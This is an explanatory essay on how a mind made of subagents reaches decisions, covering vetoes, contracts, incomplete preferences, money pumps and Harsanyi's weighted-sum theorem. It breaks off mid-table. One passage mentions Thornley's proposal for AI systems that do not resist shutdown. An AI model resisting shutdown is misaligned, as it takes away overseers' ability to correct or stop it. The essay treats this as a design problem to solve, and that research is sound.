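# How a mind made of many parts decides: as a parliament or as a single will

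## What it means for a decision to reflect all the parts of a mind

A distributed mind is an agent made of several parts that are active at the same time and jointly produce its behaviour. Each part, or subagent, can itself be described as having goals or beliefs. The human mind may have this structure, as may a close-knit group of people or a computer program that runs as many copies at once. How such a mind gets from its parts' views to one choice is a question for agent foundations, which studies what an agent is and how it chooses, and for social choice theory, which studies rules for turning many rankings into one decision. Philosophers of action also ask whose act the result is.

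The philosopher Luke Roelofs, in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (2017), imagines a case in which the parts are two people, Alfie and Bettie, who become "hyper-married". Implants carry signals between their brains, so each has the gist of what the other knows and can move the other's body without first asking. Both have stopped thinking "I" and think only "we". When Bettie judges that "we" need no bread, Alfie, who knows that they do, immediately corrects the judgement. Bettie then concludes that Alfie should fetch some, and this conclusion sends Alfie's body to the bread aisle. Roelofs holds that the same events can also be described as the couple thinking it had enough bread, changing its mind and going shopping.

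Alfie and Bettie can still disagree with the implants in place. Roelofs supposes that Alfie prioritizes speed and Bettie prioritizes certainty, so Alfie often jumps to a conclusion that Bettie would have checked. Signals may travel more slowly between the brains than within each one, which gives a conflict time to develop. One may try to move a body while the other is moving it more forcefully, or each may cancel what the other starts.

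Suppose the couple is offered a contract for a house. Alfie wants to sign today, and Bettie wants a survey first. The couple is the whole, the agent made up of the two parts, and it makes the final choice, which is either to sign or to wait. If it always chooses as if from one complete and stable ordering of its options, it has a single will. This could happen because the two come to agree, because they follow a rule both accept, or because Alfie overpowers Bettie every time. An outsider would see a decisive couple in each case, but Bettie would be in a very different position if she were overpowered than if she had agreed or accepted the rule.

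### Kinds of part

How a disagreement can be handled depends on where it comes from. Alfie and Bettie stand for parts with different goals. They can know all the same facts about the house and still disagree, because one cares more about time and the other about risk.

Parts can also share a goal but have different information. Roelofs mentions two detectives who work on separate sides of a case and update each other with summaries. Both want to find the culprit. If they suspect different people, sharing evidence should bring them closer to agreement. They don't need to share every detail, as long as each learns enough to judge the other's conclusions. They may still disagree, since people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

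A program can run many times at once, and each running copy, with its own inputs, is an instance. Instances that receive the same input and use no randomness give the same output, so ten of them hold only one view. Instances with different inputs are more like the detectives. Roelofs briefly discusses duplication in a note about implants that would store all information in both brains. There might then be several implementations of a single point of view, and Roelofs grants that it is a tricky question what exact duplication does to a person's identity. Duplication matters for any rule that counts votes, because each additional detective may bring new evidence, whereas a large majority of identical copies may show only that somebody started many of them.

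### Preference and utility

In an example from the essay *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David must choose one pizza topping together. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, from most to least liked, John ranks pepperoni, mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy, pepperoni, then mushroom.

Each man has complete preferences, meaning that for any two toppings, he prefers one or is indifferent between them. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The following numbers fit the two rankings, though many others would too.

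| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

When John chooses among certain outcomes, only the order of his numbers matters, but when chance is involved, the gaps between them matter too. Suppose the cook offers to toss a coin between sausage and cheese. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Getting pepperoni for certain, at 3, is better. If John liked sausage enough to give it a 10, the toss would have an expected utility of 5 and he would take it, even though his ranking of the toppings would be the same. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility is called an expected utility maximiser, and this is the usual formal picture of a single will.

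A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one part better off and none worse off. Replacing mushroom with pepperoni is one, since John goes from 2 to 3 and David from 1 to 2. Replacing pepperoni with anchovy is not: David gains and John loses. (The table does not settle whether David gains more than John loses, because nothing yet makes a point on one man's scale equal to a point on the other's.)

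Suppose that the pair changes its order only when the change is a Pareto improvement. It will then keep whichever topping it already has, pepperoni or anchovy. The pair is not indifferent between the two, because an indifferent diner would switch for any small bonus, such as a free drink. Here a free drink will not persuade John to switch to anchovy, or David to switch to pepperoni, unless the drink matters more to him than the topping. The pair therefore has a gap in its preferences even though neither member does, which shows that parts with a single will each do not always form a whole that has one.

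### Influence, share and preserved dissent

Someone who asks whether a decision reflects all the parts may have any of three things in mind.

- **Influence.** A part has influence if a change in its view would change at least some of the whole's choices.
- **Share.** A part's share is how much of what it wants it gets over a run of decisions.
- **Preserved dissent.** A part that loses keeps its view and can still affect later choices. The opposite is silenced dissent, where the whole erases the losing view or shuts it out of every later choice.

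These three tests are working tools for comparing ways of combining parts. They are not established in the literature, and a good procedure does not have to pass all of them.

A majority vote can count every part of a mind equally and still produce decisions that reflect only some of them. Suppose a mind has five parts and faces ten decisions, each between two options, and the same three parts always favour one option while the other two favour the alternative. The minority loses all ten decisions. If the parts had divided the decisions in proportion to their numbers, the minority would have won four.

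The minority's influence is no better as things stand. If one of its two parts changed its view, the vote would go from 3–2 to 4–1 and the outcome would stay the same, whereas a change by any one of the three majority parts would flip it. But both minority parts still hold their view and still vote. If one member of the majority joins them on an eleventh decision, their side wins 3–2, and the new majority needs both their votes.

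A mind could instead rewrite the parts that lose a vote. After the first defeat, it makes the two minority parts agree with the other three, so the first vote is 3–2 and the next nine are 5–0. All ten choices are the same as they would have been without the rewriting. But when one part changes its mind on the eleventh decision, it is outvoted 4–1, and the choice doesn't change.

Roelofs's example of a couple, Alfie and Bettie, shows how little can separate persuading a part of a mind from rewriting it. Alfie can act directly on Bettie's beliefs, but Roelofs counts this as something like persuasion only if the new belief goes away once Bettie is no longer satisfied with the support for it. Without that condition, Alfie could delete Bettie's worries about the house, and the couple would sign without visible conflict because she would have no basis left for objecting.

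A part's share, meaning how much it gets of what it wants, can differ from its influence. A part that happens to agree with a dictator gets everything it wants but has no influence. If a part may choose only between its two least favoured options, it has influence but still gets little of what it wants. Counting how often a part gets its favourite option is a rough measure of share, since the part may care more about one decision than about all the others together.

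### Where the idea comes from

The comparison between a mind and a political community is ancient. In the *Republic*, Plato looks for justice first in the state and then in the individual. He asks, in a passage quoted in the commentary *Plato's Republic*, whether we learn, get angry and desire with three different parts or "with the whole of our soul".

Researchers in artificial intelligence revived the idea. In *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, Marvin Minsky (1977) presented a theory he had developed with Seymour Papert, in which the mind is an organised society of very simple agents that communicate. The motivation was partly practical. Minsky's 1986 book, *The Society of Mind*, describes earlier attempts to build a robot that could stack blocks, and *Examining the Society of Mind* quotes the relevant passages. No single method worked well. The robot could rarely make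 out an object's shape by vision alone and also had to use knowledge of what objects it was likely to encounter.

In the book's *Prologue*, Minsky promises to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". His agents are therefore often simpler than a subagent with its own beliefs and goals, though some of them do conflict. In the section *Conflict*, a child's mind contains Builder, which makes towers, and Wrecker, which knocks them down. They disagree about whether a tower is high enough to smash. Both work under a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, but no agent weighs the two sides and rules between them. The longer they disagree, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes against its own rivals, until Eat or Sleep may take over.

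Minsky did not think people could simply drop the idea of a single self. *One Self or Many?*, another section of the book, contrasts a "single-self view" with a "multiple-self view" and finds that neither ever fully satisfies us. It keeps the notion of a Self, but as a collection of ideas about what the mind is and ought to be, not as a central ruler.

Jon Doyle's *A Society of Mind* (1983) listed proposals whose subagents ranged from large numbers of simple, neuron-like mechanisms to Freud's id, ego and superego, each nearly as complex as the whole person. To make such proposals comparable, Doyle treated the state of a mind as a set *S* of elements. Each subagent *a* has a range *D*ₐ of elements that can belong to it, and its state is the overlap *S* ∩ *D*ₐ. Each element restricts the states in which it may occur, and the mind can be in state *S* only if *S* satisfies the restrictions of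 every element in *S*. The parts limit one another without a central supervisor. Doyle did not require them to understand one another, so subagent *a* may hold that *b* makes a statement that *b* does not make.

Researchers in agent foundations have since returned to subagents, with more interest in what holds them together. The essay *well foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* treats an intelligent agent as a coalition and calls it coherent insofar as its subagents can act as one even when they disagree. A person who settles an inner conflict and keeps to the decision is coherent in this sense, even if part of that person would have decided otherwise. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* suggests instead that inconsistent preferences may protect an agent against parts that game its internal rewards, though this conjecture has so far not been formalized. *Probabilistic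 Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) is a more formal attempt. It develops a theory of how subagents could combine into one agent inside a neural network, the type of program behind current AI models.

### Inner workings and as-if description

Writers on subagents make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a mind really contains several parts with goals or beliefs, and that their interaction produces its choices. The second is only that the mind chooses as if it had such parts.

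A single diner might refuse to swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, just as John and David do. Describing her as a committee of two would correctly predict her refusals. But she may just be attached to whatever is on her plate, too tired to compare, or short of information about anchovies. The committee description summarizes her choices well in all these cases, so its accuracy is not evidence that her mind has two parts.

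The claim about inner workings is bolder, and some philosophers reject it outright. Roelofs quotes E. J. Lowe's view that descriptions of the mind as a group of lesser selves "are not intelligible if taken literally". Roelofs replies that a person might contain rational agents without being aware of them as such, just as Alfie and Bettie could act as "we" without keeping track of who is who. This reply shows only that a mind could have such parts, and whether any actual mind does is an empirical question. Roelofs leaves it to cognitive science to find out which processes depend on which others and which can conflict.

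People who have lost the corpus callosum, the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres, are the most promising case. Such a person usually acts as one agent. In controlled experiments, however, the hemispheres can fail to coordinate, and the person may do something without knowing why, or even without knowing that they did it. These experiments, much more than ordinary behaviour, have led some philosophers to conclude that there are two minds in one head, though others disagree.

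The same difficulty affects the three tests. The five-part mind that let its losing parts keep their view made the same first ten choices as the one that rewrote those parts, and an observer could describe either mind as a single will with stable preferences. To find out whether dissent survives, the observer has to look inside the mind or wait until some part changes its view.

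## Unanimity: when every part has a veto

John and David changed their pizza only when the change was a Pareto improvement, so in effect each of them had a veto. A mind could work the same way, staying in its current state until it gets an offer that no part objects to. John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, proposed this as a general model of agents in his essay *Why Subagents?* (2019). Four years later he had changed his view, and in *Why Not Subagents?* he and David Lorell (the John and David of the example) argued that the parts would do better to agree to give up some of their vetoes, and that doing so would turn them into a single will.

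### Protection against losing trades

According to one argument, an agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will waste resources. Suppose a diner prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, and will pay a penny for any swap she prefers. If she starts with pepperoni, a trader can sell her anchovy, then mushroom, then pepperoni again. She now has the pizza she started with and three pennies fewer. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

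The same trader cannot money-pump John and David, even though the pair has a gap in its preferences. They accept a trade only if it leaves neither of them worse off, counting the penny, so no series of accepted trades can leave either worse off than at the start. Ending up with the original pizza and three fewer pennies would be worse for both (assuming both like money), so one of them must veto a trade along the way. Wentworth concluded in 2019 that an agent that wastes nothing may be a committee rather than a maximiser.

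Wentworth's committee had two members, one who wanted pepperoni and didn't care about mushrooms, and one who wanted mushrooms and didn't care about pepperoni. It would trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both, but it would never swap one topping for the other. A single list of numbers, such as cheese 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3, can respect all the committee's preferences, but it also predicts a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, which the committee would refuse. Reversing the two middle numbers predicts the opposite swap, which it would also refuse. Wentworth took the refusals to be a real preference for staying put, not a sign of a hidden ranking.

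He had started by asking what utility function financial markets maximise, and concluded that they may not have one. What a market will buy depends on which traders hold the wealth, and that depends on earlier trades, so two markets facing the same prices can end up with different portfolios. Traders won't give their wealth to one another for nothing, so the market never moves by itself from one distribution of wealth to another. A traveller's preferences could also depend on her past. She prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences look inconsistent until one treats "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states.

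Under unanimity every part has influence, because any part can block a change by objecting. Dissent also survives, since no part has to give up its view. Some parts can still do much better than others. If the pair starts with anchovy, David has his second-favourite topping and John his second-worst, and David can veto any switch until somebody offers sausage. Unanimity also does not determine what to order when there is no pizza yet, because it only governs changes. When a reader raised this problem, Wentworth replied that the choice would depend on the system's internal structure, which its preferences do not capture.

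### How many members it takes

Wentworth also claimed that a committee with vetoes can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of those preferences. Each member can be pictured as an axis, where an option's position is its utility for that member. The committee prefers option A to option B if A is at least as far along every axis and farther along at least one. An agent with complete preferences needs only one axis, while Wentworth's four pizzas need two: cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and the pizza with both at (1, 1).

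Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, traces the concept to a 1941 paper by Dushnik and Miller and gives an abstract example with six options for which two members are not enough. The options can be pictured as six pizzas, three with one topping each (pepperoni, mushroom or anchovy) and three with two. The mind prefers each two-topping pizza to a pizza with just one of its toppings, and it has no other preferences.

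Such a mind will not swap anchovy for pepperoni-with-mushroom, so at least one member must prefer anchovy. For the same reason, some member must prefer mushroom to pepperoni-with-anchovy, and some member must prefer pepperoni to mushroom-with-anchovy. No member can hold two of these preferences. Suppose, for example, that one member preferred anchovy to pepperoni-with-mushroom and mushroom to pepperoni-with-anchovy. Every member likes a two-topping pizza at least as much as either topping alone, so this member would have to prefer anchovy to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, which is impossible. The committee therefore needs at least three members, and three are enough if one wants pepperoni, one wants mushrooms and one wants anchovies.

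Some minds with infinitely many options need infinitely many members. Candeal's example amounts to an endless list of pizza toppings. For each topping, there is one pizza with only that topping and another with everything except it. The mind prefers each everything-but-one pizza to the single-topping pizzas whose toppings it includes, and has no other preferences. Each missing topping needs its own member, by the same reasoning as before.

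The order dimension gives only the minimum number of parts. Ten people with John's tastes and ten with David's would refuse exactly the trades that John and David refuse. Copying a part therefore changes nothing under unanimity, whereas in a vote it could decide the outcome. An observer who finds that a mind's preferences have dimension two knows how many rankings it takes to describe them, but not how many parts the mind has.

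### Committees that face gambles

Wentworth's 2019 argument left out chance, and he described the extension to uncertain outcomes as an open problem. Economists had already proved a related theorem. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, started from the classical result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which derives expected utility maximisation from a few conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries. They dropped completeness and kept the others:

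- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and *q* at least as much as *r*, it likes *p* at least as much as *r*.
- **Independence.** If the agent likes *p* at least as much as *q*, this stays true when one mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery *r*.
- **Continuity.** If the agent likes each lottery in one converging sequence at least as much as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the two limits.

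Given these conditions, and a technical condition on the prizes that any finite menu meets, there is a set *U* of utility functions such that

*p* ≽ *q* if and only if E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*.

Here *p* ≽ *q* means that the agent likes *p* at least as much as *q*, and E*ₚ*(*u*) is the expected utility of *p* according to *u*. If *U* needs only one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Otherwise it behaves like a committee in which each member calculates expected utilities and can veto a gamble.

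Such a committee can sometimes accept a chance of an option that it would veto as a certainty. John and David will not swap anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects. Suppose the cook offers to replace the anchovy with either pepperoni or sausage, decided by a coin toss. For John the toss is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5, more than the 1 he gets from anchovy. For David it is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, the same as anchovy, so he has no reason to object and they can take the toss.

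One reason Dubra and colleagues give for studying incomplete preferences is that a decision maker may consist of several agents with different objectives, as a coalition does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they did not work it out. In 1962 Robert Aumann instead looked for a single function that agrees with whatever preferences an agent with incomplete preferences does have. Such a function fills in the gaps, so one cannot recover the agent's actual preferences from it. The list of numbers for Wentworth's committee has the same defect. In its account of earlier work, *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) presents both the theorem and order dimension as refinements of the same framework.

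We cannot tell from the set *U* who sits on the committee, because many different sets of utility functions represent the same preferences. Suppose a third member joins John and David, and her utility for each pizza is the sum of theirs. She will accept any gamble that they both accept, so her veto never makes a difference. Dubra and colleagues prove a theorem that specifies exactly which sets represent the same preferences.

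### Signing vetoes away

The theorem describes preferences at one moment, but Wentworth changed his mind because of what happens over a series of offers. John would veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, their vetoes stop them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

*Why Not Subagents?* calls preferences strongly incomplete when the mind prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option. Here the mind prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. An observer cannot treat these missing preferences as ties. If mushroom tied with anchovy and anchovy tied with pepperoni, mushroom would have to tie with pepperoni, but both men prefer pepperoni.

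Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is a contract that the members sign before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how likely each offer is. Mushroom is worth 2 to John and 1 to David, anchovy 1 and 3, and pepperoni 3 and 2. Suppose the pair will get a single offer. With probability 1/4 they will hold mushroom and be offered anchovy, and with probability 3/4 they will hold anchovy and be offered pepperoni. Without a contract they refuse in both cases, so John's expected utility is ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1 = 1.25 and David's is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5. If both gave up their vetoes outright, John's would rise to 2.5 but David's would fall to 2.25, so David wouldn't sign.

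The solution is to make part of the contract random. John always drops his veto, and David drops his with probability 1/3, which a random draw settles as soon as they have signed. There are then three possible cases:

| Case | Probability | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom becomes anchovy | 1/4 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| Anchovy becomes pepperoni | 1/4 | 1 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
| Anchovy stays | 1/2 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
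| Expected utility | | 1.25 → 1.5 | 2.5 → 2.75 |

Anchovy becomes pepperoni with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and mushroom becomes anchovy with the same probability, so the overall probability of anchovy stays at 3/4. The net effect is to replace a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, which both men like more.

David still loses if his veto is gone when pepperoni is offered, because he can't stop the switch from anchovy, worth 3 to him, to pepperoni, worth 2, even if he still dislikes it. John loses when mushroom becomes anchovy. The draw alone is enough to disappoint one of them. If David keeps his veto, the pair is certain to end up with anchovy, which is worth 1 to John, less than the 1.25 he could have expected with no contract. If David has to give up his veto, his expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Giving up some influence raises each man's expected utility before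 the draw, but whoever does badly in the draw would want to cancel, so the contract works only if it is binding.

### From contracts to a single will

The same method should work wherever preferences are strongly incomplete. The contract adds a preference for *C* over *A* with one probability and a preference for *B* over *C* with another. Raising the first probability makes *C* more common, and raising the second makes it less common. The members can therefore set one probability to 1 and adjust the other until *C* is exactly as common as before. The net effect is a shift from *A* to *B*, which the whole mind prefers.

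Wentworth and Lorell argue that a mind with strongly incomplete preferences always has such a contract available, so its preferences are unstable until no strong incompleteness is left. Any remaining gaps then behave like ties, so one can sort the options into groups and number them from worst to best. These numbers are a utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* therefore claims that a group of utility-maximising subagents has an incentive to sign contracts until it becomes a single maximiser. Most economists deny that real markets behave like one maximiser. If they are right, the argument implies that there should be gains from contracts nobody has yet signed, and a third party could earn a share of those gains by arranging the contracts.

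The claim depends on which options are available. Suppose the draw lets David keep his veto. John's promise has already put anchovy above mushroom, so the pair lacks a preference only between anchovy and pepperoni, which Wentworth and Lorell would count as a tie. Now suppose pepperoni with a free drink is also available. Both men prefer it to plain pepperoni, but David still likes anchovy better than both, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either version of pepperoni. Its preferences are strongly incomplete again, and it needs another contract.

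The utility function is also limited, since it only ranks outcomes. To choose among gambles as an expected utility maximiser does, a mind must meet further conditions, including independence. When a reader pointed this out, Wentworth replied that he had not looked much into violations of independence.

A mind with gaps may not have to see the contract as an improvement. In each case the contract changes mushroom to anchovy, changes anchovy to pepperoni or leaves anchovy alone, and the pair has no preference between the old pizza and the new one. Only the overall chances are better. According to Statewise Maximality, an agent need not prefer one gamble to another if it is certain not to prefer the first gamble's outcome to the second's, so it may refuse the contract. According to Stochastic Dominance, it must prefer the gamble with the better overall chances. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete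 Preferences* defends the second principle against the first in cases of this kind. The dispute doesn't affect John and David, since each has a utility function and expects to gain, but it matters for a mind with gaps and no members.

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. The most serious is that the members are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. John refuses anchovy without considering that it might lead to pepperoni, yet he signs a contract because of its later effects. They reply that this combination can be realistic if a far-sighted designer, or a process such as evolution, shapes the preferences of a short-sighted agent.

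They also suggest replacing each member's utilities with values that take later trades into account. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizza in exchange for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having even to someone who dislikes it. It loses this value as the time left to trade runs out, or when the members learn that there are fewer vegetarians than expected. A contract would have to be a policy that adapts to such changes. If the members expect different offers, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though bets between them might help. If several contracts would benefit everyone, the members still have to bargain over which to sign.

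### Looking ahead

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that the argument works only for one short-sighted veto rule, under which a mind rejects any option that some member ranks below the current one. The argument matters to him because his proposal for building AI systems that do not resist shutdown relies on those systems having lasting gaps in their preferences. Those gaps would be of little use if capable agents always closed them.

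Thornley proposes comparing whole sequences of trades instead. The mind rules out a sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one, and it may choose freely among the rest. Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they will be offered anchovy next, then pepperoni if they accept the anchovy. If they consider only the next trade when deciding whether to veto, they keep the mushroom. Thornley's rule forbids this, because two trades would get them pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. They may end with either anchovy or pepperoni, without having to rank one above the other.

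Wentworth objected that an agent usually doesn't know in advance which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that it can work with probabilities instead. If there is a 1/2 chance that pepperoni will be offered later, the plan of taking anchovy and then pepperoni if possible is worth 2 to John, the same as mushroom, and 2.5 to David, who values mushroom at 1. The pair should therefore follow the plan. If the chance is only 1/4, the plan is worth 1.5 to John, so it is worse than mushroom for him but still better for David. The pair then has no preference between the plan and mushroom, and neither choice is a mistake.

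This is a problem for the claim that minds will complete their own preferences. A mind that can foresee the better sequence can follow it without closing the gaps in its preferences, while one that can't foresee it doesn't know what it is missing, so it has no reason to change. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might close a short-sighted agent's gaps, but a designer could also decide to keep them.

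In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen developed this line of reply into a set of theorems. He calls an agent invulnerable if nobody can force it into a sure loss and it never voluntarily accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Incomplete preferences seem to make an agent vulnerable if it will take either of two options it cannot rank. John and David might swap hot pepperoni for anchovy and then anchovy for cold pepperoni. Neither swap goes against a preference they share, but they both like the cold pepperoni less than the hot pepperoni they started with.

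Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, prevents this. At each point the agent discards any available plan that it likes less than another, and any that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. It then avoids any remaining plan that was worse than an alternative at an earlier point. This rules out cold pepperoni, because keeping the hot one was once an option, so the pair stays with anchovy. The rule never requires the agent to choose against its preferences. Petersen proves that it makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable, including under uncertainty. For agents that make a new plan at every step, the proof under uncertainty assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this assumption for agents that reason backwards from the end of the decision problem.

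An agent that follows the rule might gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen considered a mule that is hungry and thirsty and cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it prefers hay. Wentworth objected that an agent that has settled on a plan acts from then on as if its preferences were complete, so the completion has just happened at the start. Petersen replied that the same agent, offered the same options again, might choose differently, which an agent with a strict preference would not do.

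The worry is more serious when an agent discovers options it had never considered. Petersen shows that if a decision problem turns out to be longer than the agent thought but contains no new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely among the plans it originally found acceptable. New outcomes can narrow its choices, but only up to a limit. If the options fall into separate classes, and the agent can compare options within a class but not between classes, it can still choose freely among at least one option from each class. These results assume transitive preferences and no chance events, and Petersen leaves cases that combine chance with unforeseen options for later work.

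Thornley and Petersen therefore give good reason to reject the claim that a mind must have a single will to avoid waste. They show less about how its parts will fare. In the example with a single offer, John and David could plan to accept anchovy and refuse pepperoni, and so always end up with anchovy. No other plan is better for one of them without being worse for the other, so a rule that removes only dominated plans allows this one. But John gets 1 under this plan, whereas his veto would have given him an expected 1.25.

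Petersen distinguishes a single agent with gaps in its preferences from a group whose members each have complete preferences, and he regards collusion between members as a major obstacle to building such an agent out of such a group. John and David each know what they want and can profit from a deal, whereas a mule that can't compare hay with water has no members to make one.

### The members and the rule

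After working through further examples, a reader objected that the results of Wentworth's model came entirely from requiring unanimous agreement, rather than from having subagents. Wentworth agreed that they come mostly from the way the subagents interact. If John is in charge, the same two members form a whole with complete preferences. Under majority voting, three members with consistent rankings can together prefer pepperoni to mushroom, mushroom to anchovy and anchovy to pepperoni, so a trader can keep taking pennies from them by offering one swap after another. The protection against these money pumps therefore comes from the veto, which a mind made of parts need not have.

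Wentworth did offer a reason to expect real parts behind the behaviour. If a mind consists of subagents with vetoes, evolution can alter them in small steps without causing the mind to waste resources on cycles. In most other designs, a small change would probably cause such waste. He therefore conjectured that committee-like behaviour will rarely evolve without an actual committee inside. He also suggested that in people each part has a veto only over decisions that affect what it cares about, which would fit people's refusal to trade sacred values. Testing either suggestion would mean looking directly for the parts and their vetoes in the brain.

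## A weighted sum of the parts' goals

John and David's contract left them with a shared ranking of the pizzas. They could have reached the same ranking without vetoes or a contract by averaging their utilities. The average is 4 for sausage, 2.5 for pepperoni, 2 for anchovy, 1.5 for mushroom and 0 for cheese. The pair then has a single will, and both men's tastes count in every comparison. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under conditions that look mild, a mind with a single will must combine its parts' goals in a weighted sum of this kind.

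### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about choices between lotteries. It assumes that each part is an expected utility maximiser, that the whole is one too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. It also assumes Pareto indifference: if every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, writes the conclusion in roughly this form:

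*W*(*p*) = *c* + *w*₁*u*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*p*)

Here *W*(*p*) is the whole's expected utility for lottery *p*, and *u*₁(*p*) to *u*ₙ(*p*) are the parts' expected utilities. The constant *c* does not affect any choice. The weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the same for every lottery.

If two lotteries give every part the same expected utility, the whole must be indifferent between them, so its utility can depend only on the list of the parts' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each part's expected utility for the toss is halfway between its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same must hold for the whole. In general, only a weighted sum of the parts' expected utilities, plus a constant, has this property.

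Multiplying the parts' utilities, for example, would not work. Suppose one prize is worth 4 to John and 0 to David, and another is worth 0 to John and 4 to David. The product is 0 for each prize. A coin toss between the prizes gives each man an expected utility of 2, so its product is 4. The pair would therefore prefer the toss to either prize, which no expected utility maximiser would do.

Pareto indifference alone allows zero and even negative weights. Pitis chose this weak condition so that a group could treat a sociopath's wish for an option as a reason against it. To guarantee every part a positive weight, one must also require the whole to favour every Pareto improvement.

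With that addition, the theorem is the strongest formal case for a single will that still counts every part. Vetoes leave a mind unable to rank some options, and majority votes can produce cycles, where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A mind that maximises a weighted sum can rank any two lotteries, never passes up a Pareto improvement, and takes account of how much each part cares. Anyone who rejects the sum has to reject one of the theorem's assumptions.

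### What the sum hides

An observer could know every choice John and David would make as a pair, including choices between gambles, and still not know that they were two people, because a single diner who valued the pizzas at 4, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 0 would choose exactly the same way. When the pair picks anchovy over mushroom, it goes against John's preference, but the observer can't tell that from the choice.

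A part can have a positive weight and still not affect most choices. If John's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3 of the total, the pair keeps the ranking above. Below 1/3, the pair ranks the toppings exactly as David does, and John matters only when chance is involved. With his weight at 1/4, pepperoni is worth 2.25 to the pair and 2 to David. A gamble with a 53% chance of sausage and otherwise cheese is worth 2.12 to either man. David alone would give up his pepperoni for this gamble, but the pair would keep the pepperoni.

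The weights also mean little by themselves. Multiplying all of John's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten changes nothing, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody puts the two men's utilities on a common scale. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, adds that Harsanyi's theorem covers only one fixed set of preferences. If John's tastes changed, the theorem would allow the pair to adopt completely different weights. Even with fixed tastes, the weights may not be unique. If someone else in the group had the same tastes as John, only their combined weight would matter.

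Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, closed this gap in 1994. He considered rules that cover every possible set of utilities, and required the whole to compare any two options using only the parts' utilities for those two. The weights then stay the same whatever the parts want. If the rule must also treat all parts alike, the weights are equal, so a part's side gains weight when the part is copied. Nine extra copies of John would raise his side from half the total weight to ten elevenths, and the group would rank the toppings exactly as he does.

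Both theorems assume that the parts have complete preferences. But a part may have gaps in its preferences, like the mule that could not compare hay with water, and describing it then takes several utility functions. Danan proves that no rule for such parts can meet both Pareto indifference and Mongin's condition while giving the whole complete preferences that satisfy independence, unless the whole is indifferent between all options. A single will of Harsanyi's kind therefore needs parts that each have a single will already. Otherwise, the whole could have gaps too, and prefer one option to another only when every weighted sum in some set ranks the first higher. Or it could give up independence and judge each option by whichever weighted sum gives it the lowest value.

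### When the parts disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that all the parts use the same probabilities. Suppose instead that John and David disagree about who will win a football match, and the result decides tonight's pizza. Under plan A, the cook serves pepperoni if the home team wins and anchovy if it doesn't. Plan B is the reverse. John thinks the home team has an 80% chance of winning, and David thinks 20%.

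| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| John | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 |
| David | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8 | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 |

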